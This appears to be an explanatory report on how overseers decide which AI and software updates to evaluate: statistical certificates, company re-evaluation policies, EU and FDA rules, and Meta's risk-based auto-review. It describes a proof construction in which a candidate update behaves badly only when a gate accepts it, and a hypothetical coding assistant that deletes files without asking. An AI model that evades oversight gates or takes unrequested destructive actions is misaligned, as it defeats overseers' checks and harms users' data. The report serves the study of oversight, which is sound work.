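*Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) points out that the earlier error limits hold only if the patient data come from the same distribution throughout. In Feng and colleagues' own simulations, when the better of two versions kept changing, their rule averaged a sensitivity of 68.7%, while leaving the first version in place would have averaged 71.2%.

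### Ruling out rare harms

An update can raise the average score and still do serious harm once in thousands of uses. The overseer therefore needs enough trials that such a harm would probably appear. If it occurs with probability *p* in each independent trial, the probability of seeing none in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives *n* ≈ 3/*p*, which statisticians call the *rule of three*. An overseer who wants 95% confidence that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 needs about 30,000 trials in which the harm never occurs.

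At one minute per trial, a team with 600 minutes a day would need 50 working days to judge 30,000 trials. A plan that allows one failure needs about 47,000 trials, and the overseer should choose the plan before starting. A tenth attempt has a much smaller error allowance, which would raise the number of trials required with no failures to about 77,000.

Even 30,000 clean trials may not be enough for a widely used system. They can't rule out a harm rate just below 1 in 10,000, which at a million uses a day means almost 100 harmful outcomes daily. The trials must also resemble real use, including any attempts by users to provoke the harm. An overseer who knows which situations are dangerous can test those more heavily, but can infer little about the overall rate from the results without knowing how common those situations are.

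### Why no automatic gate can be perfect

Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Self-Improvement Problem* that no automatic gate that always reaches a decision can accept every real improvement and nothing else, if "improvement" can depend on unlimited computation. For any such gate, one can write a candidate that runs the gate on its own code, then behaves badly if the gate accepts it and well if the gate rejects it, so the gate's decision is wrong either way.

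Moser and colleagues acknowledge that this is close to a restatement of Rice's theorem. They extend it to gates that only have to find one improvement among many proposals, and to gates that use randomness and err up to a third of the time. The troublesome candidate still exists if the gate is kept secret, though secrecy may stop a proposer from constructing it.

The theorem doesn't contradict Wu and colleagues' guarantee, which limits false acceptances but doesn't ensure that an improvement will be accepted. The theorem also allows a gate that accepts only proven improvements, because such a gate rejects some good updates. It doesn't apply to a gate that limits both the number of proposals and the testing time for each, because a candidate that ran the whole gate inside itself would run out of time and fail. It also doesn't apply to gates that consult people, although this doesn't show that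 people decide any better.

Limiting the test time can hide a loss of ability. Suppose a program solves all 100 tasks in a test, but too slowly for any of them to count. Each update makes it solve one more task within the time limit and get another one wrong. After 50 updates, the measured score has risen from 0 to 50, while the number of tasks it can solve at any speed has fallen from 100 to 50. A gate that measured the timed score perfectly would have accepted every update. Moser and colleagues recommend an occasional evaluation with a longer time limit, which would reveal this loss.

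### When good and bad updates look alike

Scrivens (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, asks how many safe updates a gate can accept if it must almost never accept an unsafe one. In the main example, each update gets a single score. The scores for safe and unsafe updates follow overlapping bell curves whose averages are one standard deviation apart. Over a million updates, the gate's false acceptance rates may add up to at most 1, so the rate for each update can be only one in a million. This requires a cutoff so high that the gate accepts at most about 87 of a million safe updates.

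The calculation is correct, but the result depends heavily on the distance between the curves. At three standard deviations, the same formula allows about 40,000 acceptances, and at six about 894,000. If the overlap comes only from noise in the tests, an overseer can reduce it by collecting more data, since 36 times as much independent data makes the distance six times as large. If the chosen tests can't distinguish safe from unsafe updates even without noise, more of the same data won't help and the overseer needs a different kind of test. Scrivens reports distances of only 0.06 to 0.09 in three physical control systems, so the concern is realistic for some gates.

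Scrivens argues that verifiers can escape the limit and classifiers cannot. The example verifier accepts any update whose weights are close enough to those of a version already known to be safe. If the required distance is calculated correctly, the verifier accepts no unsafe updates and can accept about half of one million safe ones. But this verifier is also a classifier, since it sorts updates into two groups. It escapes the limit because it uses a region that contains safe updates and no unsafe ones, and the theorem about classifiers assumes that no such region exists. Escaping the limit therefore depends on how well the available evidence separates safe updates from unsafe ones, whatever we call the gate.

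The verifier's demonstration on GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, is also weaker than a proof. Scrivens used 100 random probes to estimate how quickly the model's behavior changes with its weights, then multiplied the estimate by five for safety. All 50 test updates inside the accepted region were safe, but by the rule of three, 50 trials without a failure rule out only failure rates above about 6%. The safety standard was also lenient, and 92 of 100 updates outside the region met it.

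*On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2025) shows that if a system can keep enlarging the range of patterns it can fit, it may lose any guarantee of learning from limited data, even though each enlargement improved its measured results. The paper proposes accepting an update only if it improves validation results by a set margin and keeps the system's capacity below a cap that depends on the amount of data. The guarantee has to hold for every possible data distribution. Large neural networks often learn well without meeting such conditions, so the cap would probably reject many useful updates.

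### What evaluation costs in practice

In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, Wahi (2026) measured how a self-improving system divides its computation. The system rewrites the instructions for AI agents that do work such as reviewing contracts. One model diagnoses failures, a second proposes a small edit and a third grades the edit. The system then runs the agent on a set of test cases. In one run with 100 cases, these three steps used about 15,000 tokens in total, and running the test cases used about 45 million, roughly 3,000 times as many. Wahi has full figures for only this run and treats the ratio as a rough order of magnitude.

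Measuring the pass rate took more resources than the automatic checks and the AI grader, but it caught faults they missed. In about 50 rounds on ten sets of cases, the system rejected or reversed 13 edits. Six of these had passed both the automatic checks and the AI grader but lowered the measured pass rate, in one case from 88.9% to 33.3%.

Even so, the evaluation falls far short of a statistical certificate. The system keeps an edit if the pass rate on its training cases is at least as high as before, so it compares each version only with the latest one and reuses the same cases. The largest held-out set had 19 cases, and most had between four and eight. If the 45 million tokens covered each of the 100 cases once, each case used about 450,000 tokens. Certifying a 5-point gain with the 8,100 paired tests from the formula would then take over 7 billion tokens, since both versions have to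 run on every case.

Confirmation can also take much less time than training. In Wu and colleagues' image experiment, training and development took about four hours, while both rounds of confirmation together took about a minute, because the classifier needed only a moment for each image and the correct labels already existed. Statistical certificates are therefore already practical for models like this one. For agents that work for a long time on each task, an overseer will often be able to certify only large gains, or will have to combine many small updates and test them as one.

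## Rules that decide which model versions are evaluated again

A safety evaluation of a leading AI model covers much more than a statistical certificate, which covers one chosen score. Testers try to find out whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon or break into well-defended computers, whether it deceives its users, and whether its safeguards hold up when people try to get around them. Companies update their models too often to repeat all of this for every version, so their safety policies include rules about which updates need a new evaluation and which can rely on earlier results.

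### How long an evaluation takes

Companies publish little about how much money or staff time evaluations take, but their announcements give some idea of how long they last. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra had reached "Critical" cybersecurity capability, the highest level in its safety policy. On September 1, after more evaluations, it confirmed in *Path to Astra* that the model had reached that level. The two announcements were 25 days apart and concerned one kind of risk in one model.

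Outside reviews take at least as long. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February 11 report on possible sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 and published the review 29 days after the report. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on November 5, assessed models as they stood on July 15, 113 days earlier. METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from those models was low, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

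More capable models also need longer tests. METR tested an early version of Claude Mythos Preview during a limited window in March 2026. According to The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*, METR estimated that the model would succeed half the time on tasks that take a person at least 16 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. Narrowing that range would probably require writing many more tasks that take people days.

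Anthropic's experience suggests that hurrying makes evaluations worse. Its first policy required an evaluation every three months. Anthropic (2026) reports that it once finished an evaluation three days late and then extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed work. The shorter schedule had pushed teams to evaluate often instead of improving their methods.

Suppose a company releases an update every week and a full evaluation takes 25 days. One team working without a break could evaluate about 14 of the year's 52 updates. This estimate is optimistic because OpenAI's 25 days covered only cybersecurity.

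### When the companies evaluate again

The three companies' first policies used numerical triggers for evaluating a model again, based on elapsed time and on growth in *effective compute*. This measure combines computing power with the efficiency of the training method, so doubling both counts as a fourfold increase. All three have since dropped these triggers.

| Company | Early trigger for new evaluations | Main rule in December 2026 |
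|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A fourfold increase in effective compute, or three (later six) months of improvements after the main training | A report every three to six months, plus a separate analysis of any "significantly more capable" model |
| OpenAI | More than a twofold increase in effective compute, or a major algorithmic advance | Evaluation of new frontier models, and of updates that could plausibly reach a new capability threshold |
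| Google DeepMind | A sixfold increase in effective compute, or three months of fine-tuning progress | Checks for dangerous capability levels throughout a model's life |

Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in July, the company's regular Risk Reports cover every model available to the public at the time and some that only its staff use. Between reports, Anthropic publishes a separate analysis if it releases a model that it judges significantly more capable than any whose risks it has already analyzed publicly. It must also publish one within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks, either from automating research or from misalignment (pursuing goals its developers did not intend). The policy does not set a numerical threshold for "significantly".

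Anthropic can analyze similar models together if it justifies the grouping, and much of what it learns about one model carries over to the next. The misalignment section of Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) is about 60 pages long, excluding its appendix. It concentrates on Mythos 5 and a model called Model 2, and covers all the others in about a page. It argues that experience with earlier models makes severe hidden misalignment unlikely in the newer ones, but acknowledges that behavior might change suddenly with scale.

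Carrying a result over to other models is only as sound as the original result. Anthropic's February 2026 report argued that if Opus 4.6 could not easily do the job of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic, then neither it nor any less capable Anthropic model could automate research to a dangerous degree. METR (2026) judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic's models had already reached the top of most of the relevant tests, so the finding rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees, as METR noted in its updated review. Extending a result from Opus 4.6 to weaker models is reasonable when the danger comes from what a model can do, but much less reasonable when it comes from how a model behaves, because a weaker model can easily behave worse.

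OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) applies to any new or updated deployment that might plausibly reach a capability threshold whose risks existing safeguards do not address. These deployments include every new frontier model OpenAI releases, incremental updates with unexpectedly large gains in capability, and changes to an existing model's availability that make earlier reports inapplicable, such as letting customers fine-tune it. OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, 2026), but the 2025 version is still the latest published.

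To limit the work, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes a set of "scalable" evaluations that models within its scope go through before deployment. Slower methods, such as attacks by human experts and "resource-intensive third party evaluations", provide additional evidence on whether a model has crossed a threshold. OpenAI also records the foreseeable conditions under which its reasons for accepting a model's risks would no longer hold. This is useful for any overseer because it settles in advance what would make an evaluation out of date.

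Google DeepMind's current *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) dates from April. Like the other two, it is organized around capability levels at which a model could cause severe harm without further safeguards. The analysis *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* considers it an improvement on the previous version but finds that it still relies on the company's internal judgment, with limited accountability to outsiders.

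### The European Code of Practice

The European Union's rules focus more on behavior. The safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio et al., 2025) gives companies a way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. According to the European Commission, it is relevant only to the few companies with the most advanced models. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have signed it.

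The Commission's 2025 guidelines treat everything a company develops from the same large initial training run as one model, so a fine-tuned version usually counts as a change to an existing model rather than a new one. The Code requires a full risk assessment before a model first goes on the market. After that, companies run lighter tests, such as automated ones, at points they define themselves by time, computing power or other measures.

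A company has to update its assessment if something materially undermines its reasons for considering the risks acceptable. The Code's examples include further training that materially changes the model's capabilities or its *propensities* (how it tends to behave). If the company makes such a change deliberately, it has to finish the new assessment before releasing the changed model. For its most capable models, it also has to send regulators an updated report at least every six months, with some exceptions.

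A company has lighter duties for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than one that has already gone through the process. It doesn't need independent outside evaluators, according to *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, and *Overview of the Code of Practice* says it doesn't have to publish a summary of its report. To qualify, the new model must do no better than the earlier one on relevant lightweight benchmarks, apart from negligible differences. The company must also foresee no materially different way for the model to cause harm, and know of no difference in its behavior or safeguards that would increase the risk.

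### Approving future changes in advance

In 2022 the US Congress gave the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, clear authority to approve changes to a device in advance through a *predetermined change control plan*. The manufacturer submits the plan with the device, and the FDA reviews both. The manufacturer can then make any change that follows the plan without another application.

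The FDA's guidance for AI software asks for three things:

- A description of the planned changes, specific enough for the FDA to assess them.
- A protocol for making each change, which covers the data, retraining, tests and passing scores, and how the update will reach users.
- An assessment of the benefits and risks of the changes, separately and together.

Suppose a company sells software that looks for strokes on brain scans. Its plan might allow it to retrain the software on images from new scanners if the new version still detects at least 92% of strokes and correctly clears at least 90% of healthy patients on a protected set of test images. The company couldn't release a version under the plan if it detected only 91% of strokes, or if it was intended for children and the plan covered only adults.

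The FDA can review one plan that covers many updates, while the manufacturer tests each update. US law also limits gradual decline through repeated approvals. A manufacturer that seeks clearance for a new device by showing that it is equivalent to an existing one must compare it with the version the FDA cleared, not a version later changed under a plan.

This approach suits software with a narrow purpose and a measurable result, and a chatbot has neither. Its maker could list the kinds of training it plans to do, but setting passing scores for everything the training might affect would be hard.

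### A small fine-tune that changes behavior

Suppose a company fine-tunes its coding assistant to interrupt users less often. The extra training takes a thousandth of the computing power of the original training. The new version scores the same as the old one on tests of programming, biology and hacking. But in about one session in 200, it now deletes seemingly unused files without asking.

| Rule | What happens to the new version |
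|---|---|
| Early compute triggers | Nothing, because the extra training is far too small. The time limits that went with some of them would lead to an evaluation within months. |
| Anthropic's policy | No separate analysis, because the model is no more capable. The next Risk Report covers it, up to six months later and perhaps grouped with the old version. |
| OpenAI's frameworks | If OpenAI runs its capability tests, the version passes. Nothing suggests that it has reached a new threshold. |
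| Google DeepMind's framework | Probably nothing, since the model is no closer to a dangerous capability level. |
| EU Code | A new assessment before release, if the company knows about the behavior and it materially affects a risk that the Code covers. |
| A plan like the FDA's | The version fails if the protocol limits deletions without permission. If this kind of training is not in the plan, the company needs a new approval. |

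The EU Code and an FDA-style plan are the only rules here that could stop the release, but either could miss the behavior if no one looked for it. The Code requires that a company know of no difference between the versions that increases the risk, and a company that doesn't compare their behavior may well know of none. A plan would catch the deletions only if whoever wrote it had thought of them or had left this kind of training off the list.

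The behavior may also be too minor for any of the safety frameworks. OpenAI's governance framework, for example, covers severe harms such as a single incident that contributes to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses. A customer's lost files are left to ordinary product testing. After the sycophancy release, OpenAI said it would formally treat problems with a model's behavior as reasons to block a launch, so its ordinary review might catch the deletions even though its capability thresholds would not.

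The same habit would be more worrying in agents that work on a company's own research systems, where the files might include safety tests or activity logs. In its August report, Anthropic considers catastrophic harm from customers' use unlikely compared with harm from use inside the company.

The company could catch this fault by running both versions through 2,000 simulated coding sessions and counting the deletions that nobody requested. At a rate of one in every 200 sessions, the new version should make about ten. This comparison takes far less work than a full evaluation, and the company could do it for every update. It would still miss changes that nobody thought to count and changes too rare to show up in a sample of that size.

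### Proportion, and the updates that slip through

There is a strong case for matching the evaluation to the change. Experts who spend a month testing an update that corrects a few translations can't spend that month testing a model that might be able to attack computer networks. Requiring a full evaluation every time would also delay safety fixes. If users discover a way around a model's safeguards, the company should be able to release a correction within days.

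The main objection is that a company can make a large change through many small ones. As with Feng and colleagues' diagnostic software, the outcome depends largely on which earlier version the company uses for comparison. Suppose an update counts as significant if it gains 10 points on a capability scale, and each update gains three. No update will trigger an evaluation if the company compares each version with the one just before it. If it uses the last fully evaluated version instead, the fourth update will trigger one, because the total gain will have reached 12 points.

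Anthropic's current rule is somewhat vulnerable to this problem. It compares a new model with every model whose risks Anthropic has publicly analyzed, including in a system card, the document that accompanies a model's release. If each small update comes with a brief analysis, the standard for comparison rises each time. The regular Risk Reports limit the effect because no public model can go much more than six months without one. OpenAI's rule is less vulnerable because its capability thresholds stay fixed, however many updates it takes for a model to reach them.

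The old compute triggers worked well for catching small increases that added up. If each version used 20% more effective compute than the last, the eighth would pass the fourfold limit. But they would have missed the change to the coding assistant, and any large gain in ability from a small amount of training. It would probably work best to combine a quick comparison of behavior for every update, a fixed reference version for measuring accumulated change, and a full evaluation after a set period even if nothing else has triggered one.

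The companies also decide for themselves whether a change is significant, and this is becoming harder. When Anthropic released Opus 4.6, it said that ruling out that the model had reached its threshold for automated AI research required more subjective judgment than it would like. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the company paused the general release of new advanced models on November 30 so that its safety measures could keep up.

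*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes that the law should require outside evaluators who work inside AI companies with employee-like access. Anthropic, which Amodei heads, has begun working with such evaluators. They could examine an update before release instead of reviewing a report months later, and challenge a company's view that a change is too small to matter. But they can't examine every update in depth either, so they still need a way to choose which ones to examine.

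## Spending the budget by risk

The riskiest changes are not always the best ones to examine first, because checking some of them would take a lot of work or would probably miss the fault.

### Loss prevented per dollar

Suppose that unchecked changes take effect, and that whenever a check finds a defect, someone fixes or rejects the change in time to avoid the loss. For each change, let

- *p* be the chance that it contains a serious defect,
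- *L* the loss if that defect takes effect,
- *d* the chance that the check finds the defect if there is one,
- *c* the cost of the check.

Without a check, the expected loss is *p* × *L*. A check that costs *c* prevents a fraction *d* of that loss, or *p* × *L* × *d* / *c* per dollar. The overseer should check the changes with the highest ratio first. Moving a dollar from a change with a ratio of 2 to an unchecked one with a ratio of 5 prevents $3 more in losses.

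| Change | *p* | *L* | *d* | *c* | Expected loss if unchecked | Loss the check prevents | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.01 | $1,000,000 | 0.6 | $500 | $10,000 | $6,000 | 12 |
| B | 0.2 | $2,000 | 0.9 | $50 | $400 | $360 | 7.2 |
| C | 0.05 | $50,000 | 0.3 | $2,000 | $2,500 | $750 | 0.375 |

An overseer who ranked the changes by chance of a defect would check B first and A last, while one who ranked them by expected loss would check C before B. Ranking by the ratio puts A first, then B, and leaves C unchecked, although C's expected loss is about six times B's. C isn't worth this check even with money to spare, because the check costs $2,000 and would prevent $750 in losses.

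It can make sense to check A a second time before checking C at all. After one check, A still carries an expected loss of $4,000. Another $500 check, equally good but missing different faults, would prevent $2,400 of that loss, a ratio of 4.8. It would prevent less if it tended to miss the same faults, as AI reviewers often do.

When the budget is in hours, *c* is in hours too, and the size of the budget determines the lowest ratio the overseer has time to check. Bartolucci and Vivo's threshold for reading a draft is the same rule, solved for the lowest *p* worth a reviewer's time.

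The argument about moving a dollar assumes that the overseer can buy part of a check. When checks must be bought whole, as Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) note in *Risk Is Not Review Value*, ranking by such a ratio is only a rule of thumb, and finding the best selection is a *knapsack problem*, like choosing the most valuable items that fit in a bag. If a reviewer has an hour left, one check might take 10 minutes and prevent $1,000 in losses, while another takes the full hour and prevents $3,000. The first prevents more loss per minute, but choosing it leaves too little time for the second, which prevents more in total. Ranking by the ratio does little harm when the budget covers many small checks.

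Bad estimates are a bigger problem. If A's true chance of a defect is 1 in 1,000, its ratio falls to 1.2 and B should come first. Records are rarely enough to tell whether the chance is that low, because even 300 similar changes without a defect would only show that it is probably below 1%.

### What to do with C

Accepting C unchecked costs $2,500 on average. Checking it costs $2,000 and leaves an expected loss of $1,750, for a total of $3,750, which is $1,250 more than accepting it unchecked.

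If C's expected benefit is less than $2,500, the overseer should block it. Otherwise, the proposer may be able to redesign C so that a defect does less damage, for example by releasing it to a few users first or adding an off switch. If that cuts the possible loss to $5,000, the expected loss falls to $250, and the redesign is worthwhile if it costs less than $2,250.

The overseer could also buy a better check. Suppose that for $10,000 a team can build a set of tests that finds 80% of the defects in changes like C and costs $100 per use. Each use prevents $2,000 in losses, a net gain of $1,900, so the investment breaks even on the sixth such change and loses money on fewer.

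*Code Reviewer Recommendation for High Risk Diffs at Scale*, by Paraspatki, Reznicek and colleagues, describes a similar choice at Meta. When software flags an engineer's diff as high-risk, the engineer can get approval from a recommended expert or add a plan for undoing the change safely, such as a switch that controls who receives it.

### Predicting which changes will cause trouble

Researchers have been trying to predict defective software changes since at least 2000. Much of their work is "effort-aware": it scores a prediction method by how many defects reviewers would find if they followed its ranking and read only 20% of the code. According to *Feature Sets in Just-in-Time Defect Prediction* (2022), the 20% comes from an earlier finding that about a fifth of the code contains most of the defects. *Revisiting Unsupervised Learning for Defect Prediction* (2017) says an early model found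 35% of defect-introducing changes with 20% of the effort, and later researchers reported better results from many methods that needed no examples of past defects.

*Refactoring ≠ Bug-Inducing* (2025) still used 20% of the lines to represent 20% of the effort. This approach accounts for *p* and, roughly, *c*, but it counts a misaligned button and a day-long outage as equal losses and assumes reviewers are equally likely to spot either.

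Companies have since trained models to predict serious incidents instead of defects in general. At Amazon's Prime Video, about 5% of the changes that reach users lead to an incident that requires a formal report. Kurup, Vyas and colleagues (2026) predicted these incidents from the code alone in *Deployment Risk Assessment Using Diff-Aware Features*. Their most accurate model found 79% of the risky changes, and 93% of the changes it flagged were risky. At those rates, reviewers who read only the flagged changes would read about 425 of every 10,000 and find 394 of the 500 risky ones. The researchers also prompted Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 language model, to classify the changes. It found nearly as many risky ones but would have flagged about 2,500 of every 10,000 changes.

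The number of lines changed was a noisy predictor. Dropping all the measures of a change's size barely affected the model's accuracy, while dropping the measures of code structure and complexity reduced it. However, the Prime Video data contained only 149 risky changes, and the test did not keep the data in date order, so the model might be less accurate on future changes.

Meta's equivalent is the Diff Risk Score, which estimates the chance that a diff will cause a production incident. Abreu, Murali and colleagues (2024), in *Moving Faster and Reducing Risk*, used past diffs to test how many severe incidents Meta would have caught by holding back the riskiest ones:

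| Share of diffs held back | Incidents caught, simple statistical model | Incidents caught, language model trained on past diffs |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 18.7% | about 26% |
| 10% | 27.9% | about 42% |
| 50% | 84.6% | about 89% |

A 2026 paper from Meta gives the example of flagging 10% of diffs to catch 60% of those that cause incidents. A flagged diff would then be 13.5 times as likely to cause an incident as an unflagged one, but unflagged diffs would still cause 40% of the incidents.

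Meta first used the score to relax code freezes, periods such as holiday shopping weeks when teams stop releasing changes. Meta's *The state of the research* (2025) reports that during one major event in 2024, engineers released over 10,000 changes that a freeze would have blocked, "with minimal production impact". The score covers only code. Configuration changes also cause many incidents, and Meta was still developing separate models for those.

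A risk score helps only if people respond usefully to it. Paraspatki and colleagues tested one response in a randomized trial on 15,794 diffs from the riskiest 5%. For about half of them, the system assigned an extra reviewer and warned the author who tried to go ahead without expert approval. Authors abandoned 13% more of these diffs, and 9.6% more fell below the high-risk threshold in their final version. Reviewers left 6% more comments, while the total time from submission to completion rose by only 0.45%.

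These results are encouraging, but the trial did not measure incidents. Some of the abandoned diffs may have been sound. A lower score may mean that the author made the change safer, or only that they removed whatever raised the score to make the warning go away. The trial therefore doesn't provide a value for *d*, the chance that the extra review finds a defect.

### How Meta approves low-risk changes automatically

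Risk scores can also identify changes that don't need a human reviewer. Adams, Banga and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta*, describe why Meta wanted this. Over one year, lines per human-landed diff rose by 105.9% (landing a diff means merging it into the main code). Diffs per developer rose by 51%, and AI agents accounted for over 80% of that increase. If both figures cover the same diffs, each developer's code output roughly tripled. Meanwhile, the share of diffs reviewed within 24 hours fell.

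Meta's system, RADAR (Risk Aware Diff Auto Review), puts diffs from automated tools through these steps:

1. **Source.** Some tools make a fixed, mechanical edit, such as replacing an old function name everywhere. Engineers approve such a tool once, and its diffs can then skip the risk score and AI review. Other diffs come from "runbooks", standing instructions to an AI agent for one type of task. A runbook qualifies only if its diffs caused no incidents over the past 60 days and people rarely reversed or rejected them. Code that falls under US financial reporting law always goes to a person.
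2. **Risk score.** A diff from a runbook with a strong record must be in the safest 50% by Diff Risk Score. For most other AI tools, the limit is the safest 20%.
3. **AI review.** A language model reads the diff and sorts each edit into safe categories, such as removing unused code, or risky ones, such as a possible security hole. It must find no sign of risk and give a confidence of at least 8 out of 10.
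4. **Automatic tests.** The diff must pass the usual automated checks.
5. **Delay, caps and pauses.** An approved diff waits for a set time, during which a person can still reject it. Each runbook has a daily limit of between 10 and 2,000 diffs, and Meta can pause any use of the system that causes an incident.

A diff that fails a step goes to a human reviewer. For diffs that people wrote, the default limit allows only the safest 5%. Those that pass can land immediately and get their human review afterward, or skip that review if they also pass a stricter set of checks.

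These steps estimate different parts of the ratio. A runbook's record and the risk score are mainly evidence about *p*, while the exclusion of financial code deals with *L*. Without such exclusions, a change like A could pass because it is unlikely to be defective, even though a defect would cause a very large loss. RADAR also excludes runbooks with "test" in their names, so that a person looks at any changes AI agents make to the tests that other diffs must pass.

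### Fewer incidents, or safer changes to begin with

RADAR has reviewed 535,290 diffs, up to 25,000 in a day, and landed 331,720 of them. Engineers reverted RADAR-reviewed diffs a third as often as other diffs, and the RADAR-reviewed ones caused incidents a fiftieth as often.

Diffs selected for low risk should cause fewer incidents no matter who reviews them. In the 2024 tests, the riskier half of diffs contained about 89% of the incident-causing ones, so the safer half caused incidents about an eighth as often as the riskier half, before RADAR existed. RADAR also selects by source and type of edit, which could account for the rest of the difference, since some edits, such as removing unused code, rarely cause outages. The rates also cover every diff RADAR reviewed, including any that never landed and so could not have caused an incident.

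So the figures suggest that the whole process is good at picking out changes that rarely cause incidents, which may be all an overseer needs from it, but they don't show that RADAR reviews as well as a person would. According to a footnote, experts examined all the incidents and apparently concluded that a human reviewer would have caught none of them. If that is right, skipping human review did no harm in those cases, but the company that runs the system made this judgment in hindsight.

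During the rollout, Meta relaxed one risk limit from the safest 25% of diffs to the safest 50%, and RADAR's approval rate reached 60%. Adams and colleagues don't report the earlier approval rate or separate incident rates for the two periods, so it is hard to know how the change affected approvals or incidents.

They also report that RADAR reduced the median time to close a diff by "over 330%". This can't be true, since a 100% reduction would bring the time to zero. They may mean that human-reviewed diffs took 330% longer, or 4.3 times as long, which would be a reduction of about 77%. The reported 35% reduction in median review time is more believable.

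*Beyond Code Generation* (2026) lists as an open question whether overseers can adapt their checking to risk without letting more defects through. It proposes an experiment that holds the risk of escaped defects constant and compares the cost, delay and reviewer time of different policies. RADAR's record can't settle the question because Meta did not assign diffs to the system at random, as Adams and colleagues acknowledge.

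### Predicting effort is not predicting harm

Open-source projects rarely have records of incidents, so researchers have tried to predict which pull requests will take reviewers the most time. In *Early-Stage Prediction of Review Effort in AI-Generated Pull Requests*, Dao, Pham and colleagues (2026) trained a model on 33,707 pull requests by AI agents, using only what is visible at submission, such as the number of lines and the types of files. By flagging 20% of pull requests, the model finds 69% of the high-effort ones, which they define as the top fifth by number of reviews and comments.

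The model predicts effort rather than harm, and effort belongs to *c* in the ratio, so all else equal, a high prediction is a reason to check a change later. Dao and colleagues suggest using the model to turn away large pull requests that come without a plan, which is closer to blocking C than to reviewing it. A low comment count can also mean that nobody looked at the change, which was common in the very similar collection that Duma and colleagues studied.

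The model is also less accurate on projects it was not trained on. Given one high-effort pull request and one other, it ranks them correctly about 96% of the time when both are later pull requests from the same collection, but only 83% of the time when they come from new projects. It tends to miss small pull requests that look harmless and then stall because the agent can't deal with a reviewer's objections.

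In *Predicting Acceptance and Review Effort in Human and Agent Pull Requests*, Pansuriya, Ghorbani and colleagues (2026) got weaker results from the same source of data. Their models explained only 20% of the variation in the number of review comments and 12% of the variation in time to merge. The two papers are compatible, since picking out the most demanding fifth is easier than predicting an exact number, and Pansuriya and colleagues also included pull requests by people. Still, their result is a reason not to use such predictions to plan a reviewer's day.

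They also tried to predict whether a project would merge a pull request. Their best model scored 0.958 on F1, a common measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1. Always guessing "merged" scored 0.957, because projects merged about 92% of the pull requests. They recommend using such models only for advice.

### When one ranking does not fit every change

A single ranking works only if a given score means the same thing for every change. Yang (2026), in *Heteroskedastic Signals in Budgeted LLM Verification*, tested this on AI answers to programming and mathematics problems. The system had the budget to check only some of the answers, so it ranked them by a measure of the model's uncertainty divided by how much of the budget each check was expected to use.

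In one experiment, this rule checked 31% of the answers in the cheapest quarter, where 42% were wrong, and only 15% in the most expensive quarter, where 71% were wrong. The uncertainty score also predicted poorly which of the expensive answers were wrong. Yang then ranked the answers within each quarter, which brought the share checked to about 19% in both quarters and raised the proportion of checks that found an error from 61% to 66%.

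Separate rankings did not always help. With one model's programming answers and a 10% budget, they raised the proportion of checks that found an error from 71% to 88%. With another model's mathematics answers, they lowered it from 52% to 32%. Yang's solution is to try both methods on a sample first and use separate rankings only if they do better there. The models were small, and Yang counted errors found per check, not per unit of budget, so the gains may be smaller for an overseer whose checks use different amounts of the budget. An overseer can easily run a similar test on past changes by checking whether configuration edits caused incidents as often as, say, payment code edits with the same risk score.

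Some faulty changes are also easier for a reviewer to correct than others. Park and colleagues ranked 720 answers, half of them wrong, by a formula much like the ratio here, but with *d* replaced by an estimate of how easily a reviewer could correct the error. They compared this ranking with one based on risk alone, when reviewers had time for 144 answers. Nearly all of the 144 answers chosen by each ranking were wrong, but the reviewers could correct about 102 of those chosen by the formula, compared with 43 of those chosen by risk.

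The formula never selected any of the 60 answers that overstated how widely a finding applied, because the evidence did not point to one obvious correction. The formula also left more harm unreviewed than ranking by risk did when Park and colleagues weighted errors by severity. Their main measure does not count withholding a wrong answer as a benefit if nobody can repair it. An overseer who can reject a change should therefore rank changes using the chance of finding a defect, not the chance of fixing it. Otherwise, the overseer will neglect faults that are easy to see but hard to repair.

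The ranking also depends on what happens to unchecked changes. In *Test-Time Scaling via Budgeted Multi-Attribute Verification*, Xue, Cheng and colleagues (2026) assume that the overseer withholds them and wants to certify as many good candidates as possible. Each candidate must pass several noisy checks. The budget needed to certify it grows with 1/gap², where the gap is how far its true score lies above the pass mark, so a candidate with half the gap needs four times the budget.

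Their algorithm estimates how much of the budget each candidate needs as it goes, certifies the good candidates that need the least first, and leaves the rest undecided. They prove that when the permitted chance of error is very small, essentially no equally reliable method can certify more. On 100 school mathematics problems, it certified more correct answers than a method that ignored how much of the budget each check would use. Spreading a small budget evenly certified almost none. Some certified answers were still wrong because the checks relied on the same model that had written the answers.

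Counting certificates favors easy changes over important ones, but an overseer who blocks unchecked changes can rank them by value instead. The purpose of a check is then to release the benefit of a sound change. If a sound change brings a benefit *V*, a defective one brings none, and the check passes every sound change, the expected gain from checking is (1 − *p*)*V* − *p*(1 − *d*)*L*. The second term is the loss from defects that the check misses. With some assumed benefits for the three changes, the order is reversed:

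| Change | Benefit if sound | Expected gain from checking | Gain per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | $20,000 | $17,250 | 8.6 |
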